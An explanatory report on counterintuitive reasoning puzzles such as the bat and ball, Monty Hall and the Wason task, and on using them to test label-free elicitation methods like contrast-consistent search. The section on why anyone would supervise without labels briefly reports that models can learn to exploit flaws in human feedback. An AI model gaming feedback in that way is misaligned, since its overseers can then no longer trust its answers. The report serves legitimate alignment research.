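# Counterintuitive reasoning problems as tests of supervision without labels

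## What these problems are and what they test

In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people get it wrong, nearly always by giving the first answer that comes to mind, 10 cents, when the correct answer is 5 cents. Psychologists have used the problem for more than twenty years to study how people check their first thoughts. It is also useful for testing a language model (a program trained to predict text), because the answer most people would give differs from the one that follows from the facts, while in most questions the two are the same.

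If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00. Then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The popular answer of 10 cents is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), attributes the appeal of 10 cents to the way $1.10 splits into $1 and 10 cents, and to 10 cents being about the right size for an answer. Meyer and Frederick later ran 59 studies on the problem. Byrd's summary of that work, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, reports that most people seem to reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 and stopping there. When the experimenters told online participants that 10 cents was not correct, nearly half stuck with it.

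### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined the bat and ball with two other questions to make the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily someone resists the first answer that comes to mind. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. The other describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and asks when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, one doubling earlier, though 24 is tempting.

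Frederick had several reasons for thinking that 10 cents comes to mind first even for people who end up with another answer. Respondents who answered 5 cents had often written 10 cents and crossed it out, while nobody had crossed out 5 cents and answered 10. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had been tempted by 10 cents themselves. People also did far better on a similar problem, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. There is no obvious way to split 37 cents, so people have to calculate the answer (the bagel costs 12 cents).

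Frederick's article gives only combined scores for the three questions. Of 3,428 respondents, most of them students, 33 percent got none right and 17 percent got all three. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 48 percent of respondents had a perfect score, compared with 5 percent at the University of Toledo. Kahneman's lecture gives some of Frederick's counts for the bat and ball question alone. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students answered it wrongly, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan. Since Frederick found that nearly everyone who does not say 10 cents says 5, roughly equal numbers of these students must have given each answer.

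Broader samples lean further towards 10 cents. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, pooled 118 studies and found that 32 percent of 41,004 people solved the bat and ball. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, gave the test to 2,272 German-speaking volunteers of all ages and, usefully, counted the wrong answers by kind:

| Question | Correct answer | Intuitive answer | Gave the correct answer | Gave the intuitive answer | Gave another wrong answer |
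|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 5 cents | 10 cents | 28.3% | 68.1% | 2.3% |
| Widgets | 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 55.0% | 33.1% | 10.0% |
| Lily pads | 47 days | 24 days | 53.0% | 34.9% | 8.0% |

The rest left the question blank. Of the volunteers Stieger and Reips kept in their analysis, 44.9 percent had done these or similar questions before. They averaged 1.65 correct answers out of three, compared with 1.21 for those who had not.

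Kahneman and Frederick explain many errors of intuition by attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier, related one without noticing. For example, someone asked to judge how probable something is (the target attribute) may instead judge how typical it looks, because typicality comes to mind more readily. In a direct test that Kahneman describes, one group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how closely a fictional student, Tom W., resembled the typical student in each, and another group ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each one. The description made Tom resemble students in the less popular fields and came from a source of doubtful value, so the two rankings should have run in opposite directions. Instead, they matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. In the bat-and-ball problem, the easier question is what remains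 of $1.10 after subtracting $1.00, and the correct answer to that question is 10 cents.

Psychologists still disagree about the details of how people reach the wrong answer. Byrd notes, for instance, that people often know how they arrived at 10 cents, which fits poorly with the idea of an automatic process outside awareness. But both sides accept that the errors cluster on one answer, which matters more for testing a language model than the dispute does.

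### Which problems belong to the class

This report covers problems that meet three conditions. The correct answer must follow from the stated assumptions by calculation, enumeration or proof. One particular wrong answer must be popular, and someone must have measured how popular it is, since otherwise the "intuitive answer" is only an experimenter's guess about what people find tempting. The bat-and-ball problem meets all three conditions, as do several well-known puzzles in probability and logic.

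A problem is not counterintuitive just because it is hard. Frederick's example is the square root of 19,163, which is about 138.43. Few people could find it without a calculator, but no wrong number comes to mind either, so people who fail will give different answers instead of agreeing on one wrong answer.

False beliefs about facts fall outside the class for a different reason. They can be very popular, and surveys can measure them, but reasoning from the question will not expose them. One item in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is about cities that get less rain than Boston, and only weather records can settle it. A model that repeats a misconception may never have learned the fact. Missing knowledge can't explain a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem from a model that can solve two linear equations, because the question contains all the information needed.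 The correct label for that problem is also beyond dispute, which is not true of many factual questions.

### Why anyone would supervise a model without labels

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. To make it useful, developers normally train it further on human judgements: people write example answers, mark answers right or wrong, or choose the better of two replies. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that people will become less able to do this. As tasks grow more complex, models can learn to copy mistakes in human examples and exploit flaws in human feedback. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cite earlier work in which training on incorrect human labels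 made models perform worse than their base models.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the gap with the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Their five human annotators were right about 60 percent of the time, while a model given the true labels reached 80 percent. Human judgement is therefore the weak part of supervision on a task like this.

The bat and ball problem shows the same trouble on a small scale. Suppose a developer hired labellers to mark answers to it, and 68 percent of them favoured 10 cents, the same share as gave that answer in Stieger and Reips's sample of volunteers. Taking a majority of several labellers is the usual remedy for careless labelling, and it works when mistakes are scattered. Here it would make things worse, because most labellers would make the same mistake. A majority of three independent labellers would favour 10 cents about 76 percent of the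 time, and a majority of five about 81 percent.

A label-free method trains a model, or reads answers from it, without using externally supplied correct answers. Some of these methods, such as that of Wen and colleagues, search for a set of labels that fit together. Others look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. These methods assume that a base model has already learned concepts such as mathematical correctness from its training text and that they only need to draw those concepts out, so they depend heavily on what the base model learned.

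### What a base model learns from mixed text

Training adjusts a base model to predict the next piece of text. Text about the bat-and-ball problem includes the intuitive answer of 10 cents, the correct answer of 5 cents, and explanations of why 10 cents is wrong. To predict well, the model should expect 10 cents after a passage that reads like a hasty guess and 5 cents after one that reads like a textbook. Training does not force the model to settle on one answer for every context, so it can retain both answers, along with the information that 10 cents is a well-known mistake.

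To test whether prediction favours the correct answer at all, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on text in which each mathematical problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent.

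The result depended on the kind of error. With random errors, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave the correct solution a 59.0 percent share, and the smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors on each type of problem all followed one false rule, no model favoured the correct solution, with shares from 43.5 to 48.8 percent. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

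The 10-cent answer looks much more like a consistent false rule than a random slip, since "subtract and stop" gives a definite wrong answer to every problem of the same form. This evidence gives little reason to expect prediction alone to filter it out, but the evidence is thin. Another false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in a derivation, lost to the correct version (55.6 percent at the same model size), and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference. The models are also tiny by current standards. And the training text set contradictory answers side by side without correcting either, whereas corrections of the bat and ball problem are easy to find. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found the answers to all three test questions at once with a Google search.

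### Two ways to label the same problems

Suppose a test contains a hundred problems like the bat-and-ball problem, each giving the total price T of two items and the difference D between their prices. The cheaper item costs (T − D)/2, but the intuitive answer is T − D, which is always twice as much. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $2.30 together and the notebook costs $2.00 more than the pen, the pen costs 15 cents, but the intuitive answer is 30 cents.

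Both answers to every problem can be written as claims, and each claim marked true or false. One labelling marks all the correct prices true and all the answers reached by subtraction false, and another does the opposite. Both labellings pass the check that Wen and colleagues use for mathematical claims, that two different answers to one question cannot both be true. Each also follows a single rule, so anyone who had seen ninety-nine of the labelled problems could fill in the hundredth. Scattered errors would not follow such a rule, so the class requires a single popular wrong answer.

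These problems therefore test whether a label-free method returns the correct answer or the intuitive one when a set of labels could be organised around either. No published study appears to have run such methods on a set of problems built for this purpose, so the evidence has to come from related tasks, and it is consistent with three views. The view closest to Wen and colleagues is that a method that looks for labels that fit together will arrive at the correct answers, because correct labels fit together best for a capable model. A view closer to Canavan and colleagues, who list human beliefs among the features that can outweigh truth, is that the method will return whichever answer is most prominent in the model, right or wrong. A third view is that puzzles as famous as the bat and ball mostly test whether the model has memorised the published solution.

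## The standard problems worked through, and how often people get them wrong

The bat-and-ball problem is one of the easier counterintuitive problems. More than a quarter of the volunteers in Stieger and Reips's sample solved it, while on several famous problems in probability and logic, fewer than one person in ten finds the correct answer. The problems also differ in the mistakes that people make and in how often people agree on the same wrong answer. That level of agreement affects how useful each problem is for testing a label-free method.

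### Bertrand's box

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the original version of this problem in 1889. Three boxes look alike, and each has two drawers, with one coin in each drawer. One box holds two gold coins, another holds two silver coins, and the last holds one of each. Someone picks a box at random, opens one of its drawers at random and finds a gold coin. What is the probability that the other drawer also holds a gold coin?

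The correct answer is 2/3, which is easiest to see by counting coins instead of boxes. The person was equally likely to find any of the six coins, and three of them are gold. Two of those three share a box with another gold coin, and the third shares a box with a silver coin. The intuitive answer is 1/2, because the gold coin rules out the silver box and the two remaining boxes seem equally likely.

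People are right to rule out the silver box but wrong to treat the other two as equally likely. The gold box was certain to produce a gold coin, while the mixed box had only an even chance. Bertrand rejected the answer 1/2 because it leads to a contradiction, and he suggested imagining 300 boxes, as the translation in Bayesian Spectacles' *Literal and Liberal Translations of Bertrand's Box Paradox* shows. If there are 100 boxes of each kind and someone opens one drawer in every box, about 150 gold coins will appear, 100 from the gold boxes and about 50 from the mixed boxes.

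Falk (1986), in *Conditional Probabilities*, traces the error to what people condition on, or take as given when they calculate. They take as given that the silver box is out, which is true, but they inferred it from seeing a gold coin in a randomly chosen drawer. The probability depends on how they learned this. If they had instead asked a friend who knew the contents whether this was the silver box, and the friend had said no, the two remaining boxes would be equally likely and 1/2 would be correct.

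Falk came across a real case with the same structure. A woman was expecting twins, and before testing, two boys, two girls and one of each were equally probable. A test on cells from one of the two amniotic sacs, chosen at random, showed a boy. By the same reasoning as for the boxes, the probability of two boys was then 2/3.

In *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982) gave a card version of the problem to 53 first-year psychology students taking a probability course. A hat held an all-red card, an all-white card and a card with one face of each colour. Someone drew a card that showed a red face, and the students had to give the probability that its hidden face was also red. Thirty-five said 1/2, and three gave the correct answer, 2/3. Szpiro (2019), in *Silver and Gold*, points out that the paper does not report what the other 15 answered. The sample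 is small and comes from a single class, but the gap between 35 and three is too wide to be due to chance.

### Monty Hall

The statistician Steve Selvin posed the Monty Hall problem in a letter to *The American Statistician* in 1975 and named it after the host of a television game show. It became famous in 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's question about it in her *Parade* magazine column. Her answer was correct, but about 10,000 readers wrote in, nearly 1,000 of them with doctorates, and most told her she was wrong. *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* (Mueser and Granberg, 1999) reports that the mathematician Paul Erdős had trouble accepting her answer even after watching a computer simulation.

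The column left part of the host's behaviour unstated, so this wording follows Mueser and Granberg's version, which specifies it. An honest host puts a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. Under the rules, the contestant points to a door, the host opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, and the contestant then chooses whether to stay or switch to the remaining door. The contestant points to door 1, and the host shows a goat behind door 3. What is the chance of winning the car by switching?

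Most people answer 1/2. To get the correct answer, imagine 600 games in which the contestant picks door 1 and the car is behind each door equally often. When the car is behind door 1, the host opens one of the other two doors at random.

| Car is behind | Host opens | Games | Staying | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 100 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 100 | Wins | Loses |
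| Door 2 | Door 3 | 200 | Loses | Wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 200 | Loses | Wins |

The host opens door 3 in 300 of these games, and the car is behind door 2 in 200 of those 300. Switching therefore wins with probability 2/3 and staying with probability 1/3.

As with Bertrand's box, people see two possibilities left and treat them as equally likely. They overlook how the host chose which door to open. The host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, but would have opened it only half the time if the car was behind door 1. In general, if the host opens door 3 with probability *a* when the car is behind door 1 and with probability *b* when it is behind door 2, switching wins with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* is 1/2 and *b* is 1, so switching wins with probability 2/3.

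The formula also shows when the intuitive answer is correct. Suppose the host opens one of the three doors at random, and it happens to be door 3, with a goat behind it. Then *a* and *b* are both 1/3, and the chance is 1/2.

Mueser and Granberg gave questionnaires to 328 undergraduates, each of whom read about only one of the two kinds of host. On the first problem, 19 percent of the 54 students who read the full rule said they would switch, as did 18 percent of the 56 who read about the random host. In both groups, about 80 percent put the chances at 1/2. These students gave the same answer to anything that looked like this problem instead of working it out, and that answer happened to be correct for the random host.

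The study also shows that the choice of door is a poor measure of understanding. About ten of the 54 students with the full rule chose to switch, but at most one (fewer than 2 percent) gave 2/3 as the chance of winning by switching. Believing that the two doors are equally likely to win also doesn't explain why so many students stay. Among the students who explained their choice, up to half said something like "My first choice is usually right."

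Other researchers have found similar rates of staying. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews 26 articles on the problem and cites a cross-cultural comparison in which 79 to 87 percent of people stayed with their first door.

### The fruit market and other base-rate problems

In some problems, people tend to trust a piece of evidence too much. *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), a collection written to test language models, includes one. A basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man can identify either colour by touch with 85 percent accuracy. He takes an apple at random and says it is green. What is the probability that it is green?

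The tempting answer is 85 percent, and the correct answer is 17/44, or about 39 percent. Suppose the man draws an apple 600 times, putting it back each time. On average he will draw a green apple 60 times and call it green 51 times. He will draw a red apple 540 times and wrongly call it green 81 times. That makes 132 apples declared green, of which 51 are green, and 51/132 is 17/44. The same calculation in probabilities uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

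(0.85 × 0.10) / (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) = 0.085 / 0.22 = 17/44

Anyone who answers 85 percent has swapped two probabilities. The man's accuracy is the probability that he says "green" when the apple is green, but the problem is to find the probability that the apple is green when he says "green". Falk calls this the confusion of the inverse and finds it among students and professionals at all levels. The answer of 85 percent leaves out the base rate, the share of green apples in the basket.

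When the base rate of a condition is low, most positive results can be false even if the test is very accurate. Falk gives an example from prenatal screening, in which 1 baby in 885 has Down's syndrome and the test is right 99.5 percent of the time for both affected and unaffected babies. After a positive result, the probability that the baby is affected is only 18.4 percent.

Avena and colleagues report no human answers to the fruit-market problem, so 85 percent is only a plausible guess at its intuitive answer. The nearest evidence comes from medical problems with the same structure. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) describes the best known of these. In it, 1 percent of women at a routine screening have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 10 percent of women without it. A woman with a positive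 result has about a 7.5 percent chance of having cancer, far lower than most people, including doctors, expect.

People rarely solve such problems. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 4 percent of participants succeeded when the numbers were probabilities. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015), medical students averaged 7 percent correct over four diagnostic tasks, and only 1 percent on one of them. Managers did better in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (2015), giving 87 correct responses out of 442 (19.7 percent).

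These figures show that the problems are hard, but not that the people who fail give the same wrong answer. Before using the fruit market problem to test a label-free method, a researcher would need to give it to people and count how many answer 85 percent.

### Linda

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published this problem in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement?

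About 80 to 90 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose the feminist bank teller, by Bruckmaier and colleagues' account. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols, with T for "Linda is a bank teller" and F for "Linda is a feminist":

P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F, given T)

The last term is at most 1, so the product is at most P(T). Even if 95 percent of bank tellers who fit Linda's description were feminists, Linda would be only 95 percent as likely to be a feminist bank teller as to be a bank teller. The description doesn't affect the answer, and the same argument works for any two statements joined by "and".

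People go wrong because they judge by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so the option that mentions feminism fits her better. People ranked Tom W.'s likely field of study by resemblance too. Critics dispute what people understand by "probable" and "and", and how the question is asked does make a large difference. In one experiment that Bruckmaier and colleagues cite, the error rate fell from 78 to 42 percent when participants had to estimate each probability instead of ranking the statements.

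Avena and colleagues tell the same problem as a story about a dog. Alice has four well-behaved dogs at a training centre, including Hercules, and the story emphasizes how cheerful, playful or well groomed the others are. The question is whether Hercules is more likely to be a bad dog or a bad but well-groomed dog. Again, the shorter option must be at least as probable.

### Wason's selection task

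The psychologist Peter Wason devised a problem that involves no probability. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the claim?

Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other can break the rule, so it is enough to ask of each card whether it could turn out to be one:

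- A could have an odd number on the back, so it needs checking.
- K is a consonant, and the rule does not cover consonants.
- 4 is even. With a vowel on the back it would fit the rule, and with a consonant the rule would not apply.
- 7 is odd and could have a vowel on the back, so it needs checking.

The correct answer is A and 7. Bruckmaier and colleagues report that only five of the first 128 students Wason tested found it. The most common answer was A and 4, which 46 percent of the students gave, and another 33 percent chose A alone.

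Nearly everyone sees that the A matters, but the 7 is harder. It matters because "if vowel, then even" is equivalent to "if not even, then not a vowel". People follow this step easily when the subject is familiar. For example, anyone on Tower Bridge must be in London, so anyone outside London cannot be on Tower Bridge.

Bruckmaier and colleagues suggest that so many people turn over the 4 because they look for evidence that would confirm the rule, and a vowel behind the 4 would seem to do that. Another explanation, which the psychologist Jonathan Evans called matching bias in 1972, is that people pick the cards that show what the rule mentions, in this case a vowel (the A) and an even number (the 4).

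The two explanations predict the same choice here, but they predict different choices if the rule changes slightly. Suppose the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side does *not* have an even number on the other. People looking for confirmation should now choose A and 7. People matching words should still choose A and 4, and this time they would be correct, because only a vowel paired with an even number breaks the new rule. A language model that had learned to match words would therefore answer this version correctly without reasoning any better.

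### Comparing the mistakes

The figures above show how strongly people converge on one wrong answer to each problem:

| Problem | Correct answer | Main wrong answer | Gave the correct answer | Gave the main wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand's box (card version) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 6% | 66% |
| Monty Hall, full rule | 2/3 by switching | 1/2 | Under 2% | About 80% |
| Fruit market | 17/44 | 85% (presumed) | No figures | No figures |
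| Linda | Bank teller | Feminist bank teller | 10–20% | 80–90% |
| Selection task | A and 7 | A and 4 | 4% | 46% |

Some of these percentages are more impressive than others. Linda's problem has only one wrong answer, so everyone who fails it gives the same one, but people score far below the 50 percent they would get by guessing at random. The selection task allows sixteen different choices of cards, so nearly half the students would not make the same wrong choice without a strong shared tendency. But a third of them chose A alone, so the task has two popular wrong answers, and a model that failed it could give either.

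People make opposite mistakes in Bertrand's box and the fruit market problem. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. For the boxes, the odds of gold against mixed start at 1 to 1, and a gold coin is twice as probable from the gold box, so the odds become 2 to 1. People who answer 1/2 ignore the evidence and leave the odds at 1 to 1. For the apples, the odds of green against red start at 1 to 9, and the man's verdict multiplies them by 85/15, which gives 17 to 27. People who answer 85 percent use only the man's verdict, as if the odds had started at 1 to 1.

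One theorem therefore gives the correct answer to both problems, while no single shortcut gives both intuitive answers. In the shopping problems described earlier, by contrast, one rule, subtract and stop, produced every intuitive answer. In a mixed set of problems, the correct labels might be easier to predict from one another than the intuitive ones. That would give a method that relies on such predictions an advantage it lacks on shopping problems alone.

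*The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological Perspective* treats Monty Hall, Bertrand's box and a puzzle about three prisoners as cases of one bias. In the puzzle, a prisoner named Dick knows that one of the three will be pardoned and the other two will die. He persuades the warden to name one of the others who will die, and the warden names Harry. Dick's chance of a pardon stays at 1/3, just as the contestant's first door in Monty Hall keeps its 1/3 chance of hiding the prize, and the chance of the third prisoner, Tom, rises to 2/3.

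People do far better on the prisoners problem than on the Monty Hall problem, although the two have nearly the same structure. Mueser and Granberg cite research in which almost half of respondents left Dick's chance at 1/3, while only 8 percent of their own students gave 1/3 as the chance of winning by staying with door 1. Many of those who succeed with the prisoners seem to reason that Dick already knew at least one of the others would die, so he learns nothing from hearing a name. This reasoning does not always work. When experimenters described a warden who preferred to give one name over the other, which changes the answer, these respondents still said 1/3.

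Changing a problem's story while keeping its structure can thus greatly change its error rate. Researchers who disguise famous puzzles in this way so that a model will not recognise them cannot assume that the intuitive answer is still as tempting.

### What explanation, practice and money change

People persist in some of these errors even after a direct demonstration. Wason had people turn over the 7 and find an A on the back, and they still said they hadn't needed to turn it. The people who stuck with 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem showed a milder form of this.

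Lee and Burns (2015), in *Convincing people of the Monty Hall Dilemma answer*, measured resistance to the correct answer among 120 psychology students who were new to Monty Hall and had failed to solve it. Each student saw the correct solution in one of three forms and then rated how convinced they were, from 1 (completely unconvinced) to 5 (completely convinced). The average rating for a two-sentence statement of the answer was 2.18. Adding a diagram of the three possible arrangements of car and goats raised the average to 2.80, and adding 50 simulated games raised it to 3.33, still close to the middle of the scale.

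Among students who got the bare statement, those who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to be less convinced (a correlation of −0.44, from 40 students). People who are good at resisting a tempting answer may also be slow to accept a surprising one without an argument.

Practice with the Monty Hall problem affects how often people switch more than it affects their understanding of the probabilities. Lee and Burns cite an experiment in which 50 rounds of the game raised the rate of switching from 12 to 55 percent. In *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem*, people who had practised on a similar card game also switched more often, but they didn't understand the probabilities any better.

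Money had a similar effect in Mueser and Granberg's study, where some problems included an extra $100 for switching. When the host wanted the contestant to win, the offer raised switching from 28 to 78 percent among students given the full rule. At least half of the students offered the money still put the chances at 1/2. The money was imaginary and rewarded switching, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people would reason better if they were paid for accuracy. Mueser and Granberg knew of no evidence that a lack of incentives causes the error.

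### What changes when the numbers are counts

The derivations above all became easier once 600 games or 600 apples replaced the probabilities. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested this in 1995 with what they called natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts of cases from a single group. In this form, the mammography problem concerns 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 test positive. Of the 107 women who test positive, 8 have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so the solver only has to add 8 to 99 and compare 8 with the total.

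In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiments, 48 percent of participants answered correctly when given counts and 22 percent when given probabilities, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023). Counts also helped in later studies, but by varying amounts. They raised the medical students' average from 7 to 45 percent and the managers' from 19.7 to 38.8 percent. In McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis, correct answers rose from 4 to 24 percent, so about three-quarters of people still failed with counts. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023) reports a similar result, with almost no correct answers for percentages and almost 30 percent for counts.

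Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed an evolutionary reason, that humans dealt with counts of events long before anyone invented probabilities. Others think counts help because they make a problem's structure visible. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026), for example, mentions that counts show which groups are parts of which.

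An experiment in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021) partly supports both sides. When the numbers were given as probabilities, adding a tree diagram, which splits a group into branches, raised the success rate from 6 to 22 percent, so showing the structure helps by itself. When the numbers were given as counts, the success rate was 42 percent in plain text and 60 percent with a tree.

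Weber and colleagues studied why so many people fail even when problems are stated as counts. Many of their participants turned the counts back into probabilities and then got confused by the harder calculation. The researchers link this to the Einstellung effect, the habit of using a familiar method when a simpler one is available.

Counts help with the Linda problem too. Bruckmaier and colleagues write that when people imagine 200 women who fit Linda's description, they realise that more of them must be bank tellers than feminist bank tellers. A problem is therefore less counterintuitive in counts than in percentages, and an error rate measured in one format cannot be used for the other.

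The selection task has no numbers to convert, but a familiar story helps in a similar way. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar, as Big Think recounts. The officer has to check the age of anyone drinking alcohol (the A) and the glass of anyone under age (the 7). Hardly anyone would think of checking what an adult is drinking, which corresponds to the 4.

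## The view that coherence leads to the correct answer

If a statement is true, its negation is false, and two different prices for the same ball cannot both be right. Most of what a language model represents about a text, such as its subject or style, is not constrained in this way. If a capable model already represents which statements are true, a search for mutually consistent labels should find the correct ones without anyone supplying an answer.

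In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a working method. They write that a model's representation of truth must satisfy consistency properties that are "unlikely to be satisfied by many other features".

### Why truth might stand out

Collin Burns, the paper's first author, expects models to track truth because it helps them predict text, since a passage that is accurate so far will probably stay accurate. He also expects truth to be easy to read from the numbers inside the network. Neural networks often represent useful features as directions, which means that a weighted sum of these numbers shows how strongly a feature is present. Researchers have found such directions for the sentiment of a review, for example. A statement and its negation also have opposite truth values, so a researcher can test for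 truth without knowing any answers.

Burns recognised that other features might pass the same test. A model trained on human writing plausibly represents what people would say is true, and people's opinions are also consistent under negation. Anyone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents will reject the statement that it does not. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like human opinion, and that much more capable models would also represent what is actually true, or would do so after small changes to their prompts or training. He put the chance of this at roughly 75 to 80 percent.

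Burns expected the list of truth-like features to be short. Predicting text often requires a model to work out what people in general would think, but rarely what Bill Gates would think. He imagined that if researchers could list all the candidates, one to three bits of information would be enough to pick out the truth, since that many bits can distinguish two to eight features. Even if it took ten bits, there would be only 1,024 candidates.

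Burns proposed distinguishing a model's feature for truth from its feature for human opinion by using questions that the model can answer and people can't. On those questions, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50–50, while the feature for truth should give a confident yes or no.

This test would not work on the bat-and-ball problem, because people who answer 10 cents tend to think the problem is easy, so a feature for human opinion would indicate the wrong answer with high confidence. A researcher would have to identify the right feature on questions where people have no answer in mind, such as the square root of 19,163, and then apply it to the bat and ball. This could work only if the model uses the same feature for both kinds of question.

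The list of candidates may also be much longer than Burns hoped, because negation rules out very little. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer a hundred unrelated yes-or-no questions, and every one of them respects negation as long as the opposite of each question gets the opposite answer. Most of these combinations are useless to a model, but it may well represent what economists or supporters of a political party think, and each of those sets of opinions would respect negation.

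### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, reads answers from a model's activations (the numbers that make up its internal activity) without changing the model. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Does the ball cost 5 cents? Yes" and "Does the ball cost 5 cents? No", one of which must be true. The model processes both, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each.

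One set of activations comes from texts that end in "Yes" and the other from texts that end in "No", so the two sets differ in a way unrelated to truth. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations. They hope the main difference left within each pair is that one statement is true and the other false.

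Next, they train a probe, a simple formula that turns an activation into a probability that the statement is true. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of p⁺ and the "No" statement p⁻, its loss on that pair is:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all pairs. The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. For example, a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

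Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the search can sort statements into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups against the correct answers and reported the better score. This uses a small amount of supervision and keeps every reported accuracy at 50 percent or above.

They also describe a way to tell which group is false without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so a statement that joins them with "and" is also false. The group that contains the joint statement is therefore the false one.

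The choice of which group to label true matters for counterintuitive problems. If the questions about each shopping problem mention only the correct price and the intuitive price, the two labellings are exact opposites. A probe that followed intuition perfectly would be 0 percent accurate, but reversing its labels would make it 100 percent accurate, so reporting the better figure would give it a perfect score. Joining statements with "and" would not guarantee the correct answer either. People who believe the ball costs 10 cents would also reject the claim that it costs both 5 and 10 cents, so a probe that tracked popular opinion would put that claim in the same group as the 5-cent answer and label the group false.

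### What contrast-consistent search found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, factual questions and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included nine of the datasets. Across the other five, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent.

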